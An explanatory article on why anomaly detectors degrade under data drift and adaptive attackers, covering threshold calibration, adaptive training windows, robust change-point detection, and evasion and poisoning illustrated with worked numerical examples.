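# Why changing data and adaptive attackers make anomaly detectors hard to generalise

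## What does an anomaly detector assume about future data?

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that depart from an established pattern of normal behaviour. Banks apply it to card payments, engineers to machinery, doctors to medical images, and security teams to logins and network traffic. In 1986, Dorothy Denning proposed using it to catch computer intrusions. It appeals to security teams because a defender who knows what ordinary activity looks like can, in principle, catch an attack that nobody has seen before. But ordinary activity changes, and attackers can learn which behaviour raises no alarm and imitate it.

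### Model, score and threshold

An anomaly detector is a model, trained mainly on normal data, that scores each new observation and flags those that score above a threshold. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) starts from the probability distribution of normal behaviour in a given setting. It defines an anomaly as any observation x where the density of that distribution, p(x), is at or below a small cut-off τ, meaning that normal observations like x are rare. The true density is rarely known, so the model has to approximate it from past observations.

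Some methods estimate the density of the data. One-class methods instead draw a boundary around most of the training data without estimating its density. Reconstruction methods compress each observation and rebuild it, assuming that a model trained on normal data will rebuild abnormal data badly. All of these methods usually produce a score for ranking observations from ordinary to strange, and a common choice is the negative logarithm of the estimated density.

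To set the threshold, the operator chooses a tolerable false positive rate, which is the fraction of normal observations that the detector wrongly flags, and takes the score that only this fraction of past normal observations exceeds. A lower threshold catches more attacks but gives analysts more false alarms to review. Ruff and colleagues say the choice depends on the application. Medical diagnosis may justify many false alarms because missing a case is so harmful, while a monitoring system that processes large volumes of data may not be able to tolerate them.

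For example, suppose a detector's scores for normal events follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 3 would flag about 0.135% of normal events, or 1,350 in every million. If attack scores follow a bell curve with mean 4 and the same standard deviation, the detector would catch about 84% of attacks.

A supervised detector learns a boundary between labelled examples of benign and malicious activity. If the labelled attacks represent future attacks well, this is ordinary classification, and Ruff and colleagues would not call it anomaly detection in the strict sense. They think labelled attacks rarely do, because anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly and no collection of past anomalies covers every possible one.

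Much of the research on changing data in security, especially on malware, tests supervised detectors. The results are relevant to anomaly detectors because both kinds of system fix a decision rule from past data and apply it to later data, but the exact figures do not transfer. A supervised detector can miss a new family of malware because the family resembles none of the labelled malicious samples, and an anomaly detector may flag it for that same reason. A change in benign software affects an anomaly detector directly, because the detector treats anything unlike the normal data as an attack.

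### The same-distribution assumption

Any claim about how a detector will perform next month rests on an assumption about next month's data. In the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, Seldin (2025) assumes that the training observations are drawn independently from one distribution and that new observations come from the same distribution. Under these assumptions, a generalisation guarantee bounds the gap between measured error and future error at a stated level of confidence.

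In the simplest case, a detector with fixed settings and a fixed threshold runs on n fresh normal events and flags some fraction of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true false positive rate exceeds that fraction by no more than √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)). For a million events and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.12 percentage points, so an observed rate of 0.135% implies a true rate below 0.26%. This calculation assumes that the events are independent. A million log entries from one misbehaving backup job carry much less information than a million unrelated events, so the real margin is wider than the formula gives.

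In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) show how to guarantee a limit on an anomaly detector's false alarm rate. Their procedure trains the detector on one part of a clean data set and uses it to score the rest, the calibration data. Each new event then gets a p-value equal to one plus the number of calibration events that look at least as anomalous, divided by one plus the total number of calibration events. Suppose there are 999 calibration events and the operator flags every p-value of 0.01 or less. The detector then raises an alarm only if nine or fewer calibration events score at least as high as the new one. If the new event is normal and comes from the same distribution as the calibration data, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%. This guarantee holds even for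 a poor detector, although it will catch fewer attacks than a good one.

That 1% is an average over all the calibration sets a practitioner could draw. Bates and colleagues show that someone with an unlucky set can have a consistently higher false alarm rate, and they construct adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a chosen proportion of sets. Even with this adjustment, the guarantee covers only false alarms. It sets no minimum for the share of attacks caught, because it assumes nothing about what attacks look like.

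An anomaly detector assumes that new normal data comes from the same distribution as its training data. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter. Its accuracy can change dramatically, even though both are in English. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025) raises the same problem with changes over time. Probably approximately correct learning, a standard framework for guarantees about performance on new data, assumes a single distribution for training and use, although the future is likely to differ from the past.

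A defender also cannot check the assumption beforehand. In *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, Raginsky and Recht (2026) argue that nobody can verify it, even in principle. They derive bounds without using probability and include an explicit error term that measures how close the new data are to the old. They bring in statistical assumptions only afterwards, to work out when that term is small. This seems a more candid way to describe the guarantee for a detector on a live network, which depends on how closely next month's traffic resembles last month's.

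### Kinds of drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the distribution of the data or in the relation between data and labels. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) split the joint probability of an observation x and its label y (here, benign or malicious) into two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x), and count a change in either as drift. Some authors use the term only for changes in P(y | x).

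Sometimes only the inputs change. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, imagine a program that has learned to recognise cars from pictures taken on sunny days. Rain changes the pictures but not what counts as a car. This is usually called covariate shift, or virtual drift, and Lu and colleagues note that it does not affect the decision boundary between classes. But an anomaly detector flags whatever was rare in its training data, so harmless changes in the inputs set it off. Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, describe a version of this problem that can arise even when the world hasn't changed. A small or uniform training set leaves out some valid behaviour, which then looks anomalous when it turns up in use.

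Class proportions can also change by themselves, which *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines as prior probability shift. Attacks become more or less common, but attacks and benign events each look the same as before. The detector's error rates stay the same, but the share of its alarms that are real changes. With the threshold at 3 and one attack in every thousand events, a million events produce about 841 true alarms and 1,349 false ones, so 38% of the alarms are real. If attacks become ten times rarer, the same detector produces about 84 true alarms and 1,350 false ones, so fewer than 6% are real.

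The relation between inputs and labels can also change, which is often called real drift or concept shift. Suppose only a company's technicians use a certain remote-access tool, until intruders start logging in with it too. Each session looks the same as before, but a larger share of the sessions is malicious. A supervised detector needs new labels to detect this change. An anomaly detector computes its scores without labels, so if the overall pattern of traffic stays the same, the scores do too.

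Drift also differs in its timing. *CaDrift* (2026) defines abrupt drift as a change in a single step, gradual drift as a change with a period in which the old and new distributions coexist, incremental drift as a slight change at every step, and recurrent drift as the return of an old distribution. A software update that reaches every machine overnight is abrupt, and a rollout to one office after another is gradual. An ageing sensor drifts incrementally. A payroll run at the end of each month is recurrent, though arguably the real fault there is missing context. Ruff and colleagues observe that a mean daily temperature below freezing would be an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but not in Antarctica. Similarly, a detector that takes the date as an input can learn to expect the payroll run.

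None of these categories identifies a cause. Barboza and colleagues point out that changes with different causes can look alike in P(x, y) and still call for different responses. Ruff and colleagues draw a related distinction, using cats as the normal class. A dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different process. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier, and a new breed is a novelty, for which the model needs updating. Essentially the same methods detect all three, so an operator cannot tell from a high score alone whether to raise the alarm or retrain.

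### What drift does to a fixed threshold

Now suppose that the mean score of normal events rises from 0 to 1, perhaps because a new version of an office program opens more network connections. About 2.28% of normal events now exceed the threshold of 3, which produces 22,750 false alarms per million events instead of 1,350. This rate is almost nine times the upper bound of 0.26% computed from a million past events. More past data would not have helped, because it would only have given a tighter bound on the old rate.

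Papers on industrial and sensor data describe the same effect. According to *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026), a properly calibrated detector can keep raising false alarms after a change of operating regime because it treats the new normal regime as abnormal. *CANDI* (2026), on detectors for time series with many variables, reports excessive false positives when conditions change, and lists sensor drift and changes in system dynamics among the causes.

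Raising the threshold to 4 restores the old false positive rate, because the threshold is again three standard deviations above the normal mean. But it also reduces detection from 84% to 50%, because the attack scores still have a mean of 4 and half of them now fall below the threshold.

| Normal scores | Threshold | False alarms per million normal events | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 3 | 1,350 | 84% |
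| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 3 | 22,750 | 84% |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 4 | 1,350 | 50% |
| Mean −1, standard deviation 1 | 3 | 32 | 84% |
| Mean −1, standard deviation 1 | 2 | 1,350 | 98% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 3 | 66,800 | 84% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 6 | 1,350 | 2% |

The gap between normal and attack scores has shrunk from four standard deviations to three, and changing the threshold on this score cannot restore it. Had the attack scores also risen by 1, moving the threshold to 4 would not have reduced detection. If normal scores drift down instead, false alarms nearly vanish and nobody complains, but the operator misses the chance to lower the threshold and catch almost every attack. A wider spread of normal scores is the worst case in the table, because the threshold that brings false alarms back under control misses nearly all attacks. To recover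 detection, the defender needs a new score that separates the two groups again, which generally means training on recent data.

### Drift that an attacker causes

Adversarial drift is drift that an attacker causes to defeat the deployed detector. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, class it as a special kind of concept drift that depends on the detector, because the attacker first probes the detector and then designs the attack around what the probing reveals. Seldin excludes such situations from the guarantees because, in general, past data stop representing future data once the use of a model changes its environment, as when forecasts of congestion lead a network to reroute its traffic.

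Evasion means altering malicious inputs so that a trained detector accepts them. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies it as a deployment-stage attack. For example, if an intruder lowers the mean attack score from 4 to 2 by copying stolen files out slowly over a week, a detector with a threshold of 3 catches 16% of attacks instead of 84%.

Poisoning means supplying data that the detector will train on, in order to change what it later accepts. NIST counts both inserting new training samples and modifying existing ones as poisoning. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes poisoned examples that look like a new concept and therefore seem useful to learn from. An attacker who sends enough harmless events with slightly raised scores can lift the apparent normal mean from 0 to 1. If the operator then moves the threshold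 to 4, as they would for the new office program, half the attacks get through.

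## Why is it hard to follow real change and ignore outliers at the same time?

An operator who retrains a detector on recent data has to decide how far back to go. Training on only the last hundred events picks up a change in normal behaviour quickly, but the estimate is noisy and a few odd events can distort it. With the last million events, the estimate is precise but may describe behaviour that ended weeks ago. The first few events after a real change also look just like outliers. A detector that adapts to them at once will also adapt to faults and attacks, while one that waits will raise false alarms until it catches up.

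### Choosing how much of the past to use

Suppose first that the data drift but contain no outliers. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) splits the error of a model trained on the r most recent observations into two parts. Statistical error comes from the limited sample size and falls as r grows. Drift error is the gap between the average distribution over those r observations and the current distribution. It generally grows with r, because a larger r includes older data.

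For a classifier, the statistical error is of order √(d/r), where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the family of decision rules that the classifier can learn. The VC dimension measures how flexible the family is, and equals the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines in a plane can separate three points into benign and malicious in all eight ways, provided the points don't all lie on one line. Straight lines cannot separate any set of four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. Linear rules that use nine features have a VC dimension of 10.

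For the drift error, let Δ be the most by which the error rate of any rule in the family can change from one observation to the next. Over a window of r observations, the change is at most about rΔ. The trained rule's excess error, compared with the best rule for today's data, is then of order

√(d/r) + rΔ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a best window of r = (d / 4Δ²)^(1/3), where the bound is of order (dΔ)^(1/3).

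When Δ = 0.0001, no rule's error rate changes by more than 0.01 percentage points per observation. If d = 10 and we ignore the constants, the best window is about 630 observations and the bound is about 0.19. If the drift is ten times faster, the best window shrinks to about 136 observations and the bound rises to about 0.41.

| Window | Bound with Δ = 0.0001 | Bound with Δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
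| 136 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| 630 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | Above 1 | Above 1 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the window of 10,000 comes with no guarantee, even though it uses by far the most data. In this example, underestimating the drift is also worse than overestimating it. An operator who prepares for slow drift and meets fast drift gets 0.76 instead of 0.41, while one who prepares for fast drift and meets slow drift gets 0.28 instead of 0.19.

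With data from a single fixed distribution, the error tends to zero as the sample grows. Steady drift keeps the error above some minimum, because old observations stop being informative before enough new ones arrive. Mazzetto and Upfal cite 1996 work by Barve and Long showing that, up to constants, no method can guarantee an error below (dΔ)^(1/3) if it assumes only a limit Δ on the rate of drift. Because of the cube root, the drift must be eight times slower to halve this minimum.

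### Finding the window without knowing the drift

Earlier methods needed a known limit on the drift to choose the window, and operators rarely have one. They cannot easily measure the drift either, because they get only one observation from the distribution at each moment. In 2019 Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang posed the problem of choosing the window without prior knowledge of the drift, and Mazzetto and Upfal solved it with an algorithm that never estimates the drift.

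The algorithm starts with a window containing only the most recent observation. At each window size r, it compares the last r observations with the last 2r. If the two samples agree to within four times the statistical error expected at size r, it doubles the window and repeats the comparison. A larger difference means the distribution has changed within the longer window, so the algorithm stops and trains on the last r observations.

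For classifiers, the comparison is a training problem. The method takes the last 2r labelled examples, flips the labels in the newer half, and looks for the rule with the lowest error on all 2r examples. If nothing has changed, a rule that is accurate on the older half is equally inaccurate on the flipped half, so apart from sampling noise no rule gets below 50% error. If some rule does much better than that, the relation between inputs and labels differs between the two halves. The size of the difference is 50% minus the lowest error.

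With high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, apart from a very small extra term. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do substantially better. On a stream without drift, the algorithm keeps doubling the window until it runs out of data. With d = 10 and a million observations, √(d/r) falls to about 0.003, compared with 0.13 for a window fixed at 630 as a precaution.

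The algorithm also benefits when changes cancel out. Mazzetto and Upfal construct a stream in which the correct labels in two small regions flip back and forth at alternate steps. Every step changes the distribution by Δ, but no past distribution is more than Δ away from the present one, so old data remain useful. A method that assumes the changes add up would discard most of the old data.

This result shows how error scales but gives an operator little help with actual numbers. For example, the proof multiplies the statistical error by 21. The algorithm also needs independent observations and, for classification, correct labels. Finding the rule with the lowest error is computationally hard for many families of rules, although an approximate solution still gives a weaker guarantee.

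An anomaly detector has no labels and needs an estimate of the distribution itself. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) handles the case where every observation falls into a category, such as the name of the program a computer has just run. With k categories and a window of r observations, the statistical error is of order √(k/r). The 2023 algorithm requires the number of categories to be fixed and known in advance, but new programs appear and old ones vanish. Mazzetto's version removes this requirement by estimating the statistical error from the frequencies in the window.

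The difference can be large. Suppose ten programs account for 99% of activity in equal shares, and 990 others share the remaining 1%. For a window of 1,000 events, √(k/r) equals 1, which is no guarantee. Mazzetto's measure of the statistical error is only about 0.11, because the common programs are easy to estimate and the rare ones add little to it. This is less reassuring for anomaly detection than for estimation in general, because a window this short will contain only about ten events from the rare programs. Around 980 legitimate programs will be missing from it and will look new to the detector when they next run.

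Both algorithms also assume that every observation is genuine. Suppose a broken logging script produced the last 4,096 events. The window doubles until it reaches 4,096 events, because those events resemble each other. At the next comparison the algorithm finds a large difference, so it stops and trains only on the faulty data, which would be the correct response if the change were real.

### Adding corrupted points

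*FITNESS* (Sankararaman, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2022), from researchers at Amazon Web Services, models both drift and corruption. It assumes that at each time t a clean observation arrives from a distribution D_t, and that an adversary may add a displacement of any size to at most Υ of the T observations in the stream. The displaced observations are the anomalies, so faulty readings and attacks are treated the same way. The detector has to update its parameters and score each observation before the next one arrives, and it gets no feedback about its scores.

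Total drift, Φ, is the sum of the total variation distances between consecutive distributions. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. At step t, the detector's loss is the distance between its parameters and the best parameters for D_t. Regret is the sum of the losses at uncorrupted steps, for the worst corruptions the adversary could choose. In the simplest version, normal data follow a bell curve whose mean moves, the detector estimates that mean, and an observation's anomaly score is its distance from the estimate.

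Sankararaman and colleagues want regret to grow more slowly than T whenever Φ and Υ also do, so that the average loss per clean observation tends to zero. On a stream with neither drift nor corruption, they want regret to grow roughly as √T, the rate from averaging all past data.

They prove two lower bounds, which show that no detector can guarantee much lower regret. With Υ corrupted observations and no drift, any detector can face regret of at least a constant times (Υ/T)(T − Υ). If 1% of observations are corrupt, the average loss on the clean ones therefore stays above a constant times 0.01 standard deviations, however long the stream runs. This is because two bell curves with slightly different means overlap almost completely, so an adversary who controls a small share of the data can fill in the difference and make data from one curve look like data from the other.

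The second bound shows that, even without corruption, any detector can face expected regret of at least T^(2/3) Φ^(1/3) / 24 from drift, or (Φ/T)^(1/3) / 24 per observation. Since Φ/T is the average drift per step, this is the same cube root that appeared in the choice of window. The proof divides time into blocks of length H and sets the mean in each block to either 1/(4√H) or −1/(4√H). H observations are too few for a detector to tell reliably which mean was used, and by the time it has collected them, the next block begins.

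### Two simple rules that fail

The average over a fixed window of B observations does not become more accurate over time, even when the true mean stays constant. If the data follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the average of the last 100 observations misses the true mean by about 0.08 on average. Over a million observations, these errors add up to a regret of about 80,000, compared with about 1,600 for an average of all past data. A longer window reduces this error but responds more slowly to drift and keeps each corrupted point for longer. A single reading displaced by 50 standard deviations shifts a 100-point average by half a standard deviation until it leaves the window.

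Sankararaman and colleagues show that an operator who knew how quickly drift and corruption grow with T could choose B to match the rate in the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. The fixed window fails because nobody knows these growth rates beforehand.

The other rule keeps a growing buffer of normal data and discards anything that looks anomalous on arrival. MemStream, a detector for data streams, updates its memory this way. The rule protects well against isolated outliers, but a single abrupt change can make it fail permanently. Suppose the buffer holds a million events with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and accepts new events within 3 of its mean. If normal behaviour jumps to a mean of 6, only about 1,350 of the next million normal events are accepted. These are the new events closest to the old mean, so they move the buffer's mean by less than 0.005. The detector keeps flagging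 nearly everything, and it never learns from the events it flags. Sankararaman and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind can have regret proportional to T after one jump, even with no corruption in the stream.

A common compromise is to wait to see whether the odd values persist. *A Gaussian Process-based Streaming Algorithm for Prediction of Time Series* (2024) describes a simple version. The method predicts each value with an interval of three standard deviations on either side. It puts values that fall outside the interval into a bucket, and empties the bucket whenever a value falls inside the interval. When the bucket reaches a set length, the method treats this as a change of regime, drops the old data and starts again from the values in the bucket.

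If the bucket fills after ten values in a row fall outside the interval, a jump of six standard deviations fills it in about ten steps, because nearly every new value falls outside. After a jump of three, only half of them do, and getting ten in a row takes about 2,000 observations on average if the prediction stays where it was. A jump of one standard deviation practically never fills the bucket. A drop in noise doesn't fill it either, because all the new values fall inside the old interval. The method has a separate weighting mechanism that adapts to changes like these. But ten faulty readings in a row do fill the bucket, and the method then replaces its whole model with them.

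### Building a window around the newest event

For each new event, FITNESS ("Fine Tune on New and Similar Samples") searches backwards through the stream. It averages the last two observations, then the last three, and so on, for as long as the average stays within an allowance of the newest observation. The allowance shrinks a little as the window grows, because longer averages are less noisy. When the search ends, the detector scores the event with an estimate from the window it has found.

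This addresses both failures. On a quiet stream, the window can cover the whole history, so the estimate keeps improving. After a large jump, the first new event gets a very short window, and the window can then grow as similar events accumulate. Because each search starts afresh, an observation left out of one window can still enter a later one, unlike an observation left out of the buffer in the earlier example.

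Sankararaman and colleagues state regret bounds for two special cases. When the data drifts steadily without corruption, their bound matches the lower bound of T^(2/3) Φ^(1/3) up to logarithmic factors, and the method needs no prior knowledge of the drift. When there is no drift and the number of large corruptions grows more slowly than T, regret also grows more slowly than T. They give no explicit rate for a stream with both drift and corruption.

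However, the proof is incomplete. It shows that the search doesn't stop too early, but not that it stops soon after old data begin to bias the average, which the proof also requires. The allowance includes a term for noise in the newest observation, and this term doesn't shrink as the window grows. For one-dimensional data with standard deviation 1, a million observations and 95% confidence, the allowance never drops below about 7.8.

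Suppose the mean rises permanently from 0 to 1 halfway through the stream. The average of the entire history is still within 1 of the new mean, well inside the allowance, so the search nearly always goes back to the start of the stream. After 100,000 further observations, the estimate has moved only a sixth of the way to the new mean. Regret in this example grows in proportion to T, which contradicts the stated bound. The evidence for FITNESS therefore comes from its experiments, which use a version with a much tighter allowance.

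Regret is also an incomplete measure of a detector, because it leaves out corrupted observations. It rises when a detector models normal behaviour badly, which leads to false alarms, but not when the detector gives an attack a low score. The fixed-window method that Sankararaman and colleagues analyse is an extreme example. When a new observation is too far from the window's average, the method uses that observation as its estimate of normal behaviour, so the observation's distance from the estimate is zero, and so is its anomaly score. If the observation was an attack, the detector has missed it without any increase in regret.

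FITNESS has a milder form of this problem. When an attack is far from all earlier data, the search ends almost immediately, so the estimate uses little besides the attack itself and the score understates how unusual the attack is. The method can have low regret and still miss many attacks, so measuring how well it detects them requires tests that count the ones it misses.

### How FITNESS performed

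The first experiments used simulated data and measured only regret. The mean at time t was √t, and random noise, mostly large, shifted 2% of the observations. Over 50 runs, FITNESS had lower average regret than every fixed window tested.

For real data, Sankararaman and colleagues use a general version that works with an existing anomaly detector. It estimates the spread of the data instead of assuming it, and retrains the detector on the window the search selects. For a single feature, the allowance falls towards one standard deviation as the window grows. In simulations, outliers made the estimates fluctuate more under a looser setting, while a tighter setting left too few observations for a stable estimate.

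The researchers tested two underlying detectors. The first was an autoencoder, a neural network that detects anomalies by reconstruction, and the second was an isolation forest, which gives a high score to observations that a few random splits can separate from the rest. They measured performance by average precision, which summarises how many of the alarms are real as the threshold falls and the detector catches more anomalies. This measure also penalises missed attacks. A detector that ranked events at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of anomalies in the data.

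| Method | Thyroid records | Satellite images, random order | Satellite images, sorted by class | Mirai attack | Server telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FITNESS with isolation forest | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| FITNESS with autoencoder | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| MStream | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| RSHash | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Isolation forest, offline | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
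| Share of anomalies | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

One of the two FITNESS versions scored best among the streaming methods in four of the five columns. The exception is the column with recorded attack traffic from Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices. There, RSHash, which updates on every observation and discards nothing, scored 0.98 against 0.96.

The results also depended heavily on the underlying detector. The isolation forest version did best on three data sets but no better than chance on the server telemetry, where the autoencoder version did best. Without labels, an operator would have no obvious way to tell beforehand which to use.

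The satellite data show most clearly how abrupt change lowers detection scores. Both columns use the same images, but sorting them by class makes normal behaviour switch suddenly from one type of image to another. With sorting, the score of the isolation forest version fell from 0.53 to 0.40. None of these data sets contains an attacker who knew about FITNESS and tried to evade it.

### Detecting the change itself

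A defender can use change-point detection to test whether the distribution has changed, and reset the detector when it has, instead of adjusting the window for each event. But many traditional change-point methods add extra change points to fit outliers, according to Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016) in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*.

These methods typically divide the data into segments, add up the squared distance of each observation from its segment's mean, add a penalty for every change point, and choose the division with the lowest total. Suppose the penalty is 28 and distances are in standard deviations. An isolated outlier at a distance of 10 adds 100 to the total. Giving it a segment of its own takes two change points and adds only 56, so the method reports two changes that never happened.

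Fearnhead and Rigaill cap the loss from any single observation, and they show that only capped losses can withstand arbitrarily extreme outliers. With a cap of 9, the outlier adds 9 to the total loss and the false change points disappear. However, the cap also delays the detection of real changes. Each observation from the new regime adds at most 9 under the old mean and about 1 under the new one, so a change point reduces the total loss by at most about 8 per observation and outweighs the penalty for adding it only after four of them. Four faulty readings in a row can therefore also produce a false change point.

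An adversary can exploit this difficulty. Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, assume that each observation comes from the genuine distribution with probability at least 1 − ε, and otherwise from any distribution the adversary chooses, which can differ at every time step. The contamination level ε must be below one half, since otherwise the adversary's data could outnumber the genuine data.

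Li and Yu demonstrate the danger with daily air pollution readings from Beijing between April 2017 and February 2021. Fearnhead and Rigaill's method with a ceiling found two change points in the original series. After Li and Yu altered some readings to fake a change on 17 January 2020, it found only the fake one and missed the other two. Li and Yu's own method found the same two change points with and without the contamination. At each point in the series, it compares an estimate of the mean before that point with one after it. It bases both estimates on the range where the data are most concentrated, so stray values have little influence.

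When data contain outliers, some changes are too small for any method to detect reliably. Li and Yu prove that this happens when κ/σ is below the order of √max(ε, log(n)/L), where κ is the size of the smallest jump in the mean, σ is an upper limit on the standard deviation, ε is an upper limit on the probability that an observation is contaminated, n is the length of the series and L is the shortest time between changes.

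The log(n)/L term applies even to clean data, because short segments are hard to tell apart. The ε term comes from contamination. A genuine distribution with standard deviation σ can have a small share ε of its probability at a distance of about σ/√ε, which shifts its mean by about σ√ε. If an adversary controls a share ε of the data, nobody can tell whether those distant points are part of normal behaviour, so a shift of that size can stay hidden.

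With 1% contamination, the adversary can hide changes of up to about 0.1 standard deviations, ignoring constants. In a series of a million observations, log(n)/L falls to the contamination rate of 0.01 when changes are about 1,400 observations apart. Wider spacing makes changes easier to detect up to that point, after which contamination sets the limit and more data doesn't help.

### How long a reliable alarm takes

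Li and Yu analyse a complete series, but a detector in operation has to react as data arrive. In *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) work out how long detection must be delayed to keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a set level.

Contamination can mask a very small change so well that, in the worst case, a method that respects the false alarm limit will probably never raise an alarm. The size below which this can happen depends on how often genuine data take extreme values. With 1% contamination and constants ignored, it is about 0.1 standard deviations if the defender can assume only a finite variance, and about 0.02 if extreme values are as rare as under a bell curve. A change can also come too early to detect, before the method has enough data on the old behaviour for a comparison. This affects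 any newly installed detector.

Above the threshold, the detection delay at first falls with the square of the jump's size, so a jump twice as large takes a quarter of the time to detect. For jumps larger than about one standard deviation, the delay falls more slowly, because genuine extreme values become the main source of confusion. Eventually the delay stops falling, and even an enormous jump takes a minimum number of observations to confirm.

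That minimum arises because, if each observation has a probability ε of being contaminated, m consecutive observations are all contaminated with probability ε^m. The detector has to wait until this probability falls below the acceptable false alarm rate, whatever the size of the jump. After a million observations, with a 1% limit on the chance of any false alarm, the wait is about eight observations at 10% contamination and about four at 1%, again ignoring constants. The rule that waits for a full bucket of outliers uses the same logic, but the bucket's length is a guess, while the wait here is calculated from the contamination level.

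Tang and colleagues also give a method whose delay comes close to these limits. It compares the earliest observations with the latest ones, using medians for short stretches and a more elaborate robust mean for long ones. They ran 2,000 simulations for each size of jump, each with 2,400 observations and a change after the first 600. With 10% contamination, jumps of up to 0.03 standard deviations produced no more alarms than no jump at all for one type of genuine data. For another type, with more extreme values, the same was true of jumps up to 0.01 standard deviations. For large jumps, the delay levelled off, as the theory predicts. However, the simulated contamination was random noise centred on zero, which is much easier to handle than the worst case in the theory.

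The method needs the contamination level as an input. Entering a high value to be cautious raises the thresholds and delays detection, but the guarantee fails if the value is too low, and attackers have an incentive to exceed the expected level. An attacker who supplies a steady share of the data can also push a detector's window in a chosen direction.

Most detectors monitor many features at once, which makes small changes harder to find. For data with fairly rare extreme values, Tang and colleagues guarantee detection only when the jump's overall size exceeds the order of ε√(p log(1/ε)), where ε is the fraction of contaminated data and p is the number of features. With 1% contamination, the expression is about 0.02 for one feature and 0.21 for a hundred. They suspect a better analysis could improve some of their results for many features, and others have proved requirements for bell-curve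 data that depend less on p.

All of these methods assume that most of the data is genuine, which may not hold during an attack. The Mirai data set begins with benign traffic, but once the attack starts, every packet counts as anomalous until the attack ends. These packets are still a minority of the whole stream, about 122,000 of 764,136 (16%). A change-point method would quickly and correctly report that the traffic had changed. If the operator then reset the detector to fit the new data, it would learn the attack as normal.

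## What is different about drift caused by an attacker?

An attacker changes the data in response to the detector, and will change them again when the operator replaces it. Most of the methods above treat drift as if it would be the same whichever detector was running.

### Three properties of adversarial drift

Sethi and Kantardzic name three properties that distinguish adversarial drift from other concept drift. First, only the malicious class changes. Second, the change depends on the deployed model. Third, the change is meant to cause errors in that model, so it matters only if it makes the model perform worse.

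If normal data stay the same, so does the false positive rate. Bates and colleagues' guarantee on false alarms still holds during an evasion attack, because it covers only normal events. An operator who watches the false positive rate will see nothing wrong while the detector misses more and more attacks. Normal data are more likely to stay the same under evasion than under poisoning, since a poisoner may send harmless events that change what looks normal. Ordinary drift also continues during an attack, so a defender rarely sees the attacker's change by itself.

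The second property undermines the drift bounds of the previous section. Mazzetto and Upfal assume independent observations from a sequence of distributions that does not depend on the defender's rule. If attackers react to the deployed rule, tomorrow's distribution depends on today's rule, which depends on earlier observations, so the observations are no longer independent. The bound also covers only the rule's error on current data, before anyone has reacted to the rule.

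The drift can also be very fast. Suppose 10% of observations are attacks and the rule catches all of them. When the attackers switch to a version that the rule accepts, the rule's error rate rises by 10 percentage points in one step, so Δ is at least 0.1. With a VC dimension d of 10, the minimum error (dΔ)^(1/3) is then 1, ignoring constants, which is no guarantee. An adaptive window would recover from a single switch by shrinking and then growing again on the new data, but the attackers can switch again as soon as the new rule is in use.

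Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) objected in *Adversarial Classification* that methods designed for concept drift let the data change over time, but not in response to the classifier. The work on contaminated data comes closer to modelling an attacker, since Sankararaman and colleagues, and Li and Yu, let an adversary choose the corrupted observations. However, their guarantees apply to the estimate of normal behaviour, not to the share of attacks that the detector catches.

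### Evading, retraining and evading again

*Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with the same main title, describes fraudsters who find out that huge transactions are likely to raise alarms and start making smaller ones more often. Suppose honest card payments follow a bell curve with a mean of €50 and a standard deviation of €15, and a bank's detector looks only at the amount, flagging every payment above €95. Fraudsters who used to take €200 at a time switch to €90. The bank learns of these frauds from customers' complaints and lowers the threshold to €80, which would have caught them all, but the fraudsters then switch to €75.

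| Bank's threshold | Honest payments flagged per million | Fraudsters' response | Payments needed to steal €1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €95 | 1,350 | €90 | 20 |
| €80 | 22,750 | €75 | 24 |
| €65 | 158,655 | €60 | 30 |

Each new threshold catches every fraud in the data the bank used to choose it, but stops catching any once the fraudsters respond. If frauds had shrunk to €90 for an unrelated reason, the €80 threshold would have kept working.

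With each round, the bank annoys more honest customers, and the fraudsters need more payments to steal the same amount (with €200 payments they needed only nine). The contest stops when one side decides that another round isn't worthwhile, and the bank cannot predict when that will be from past payment data alone.

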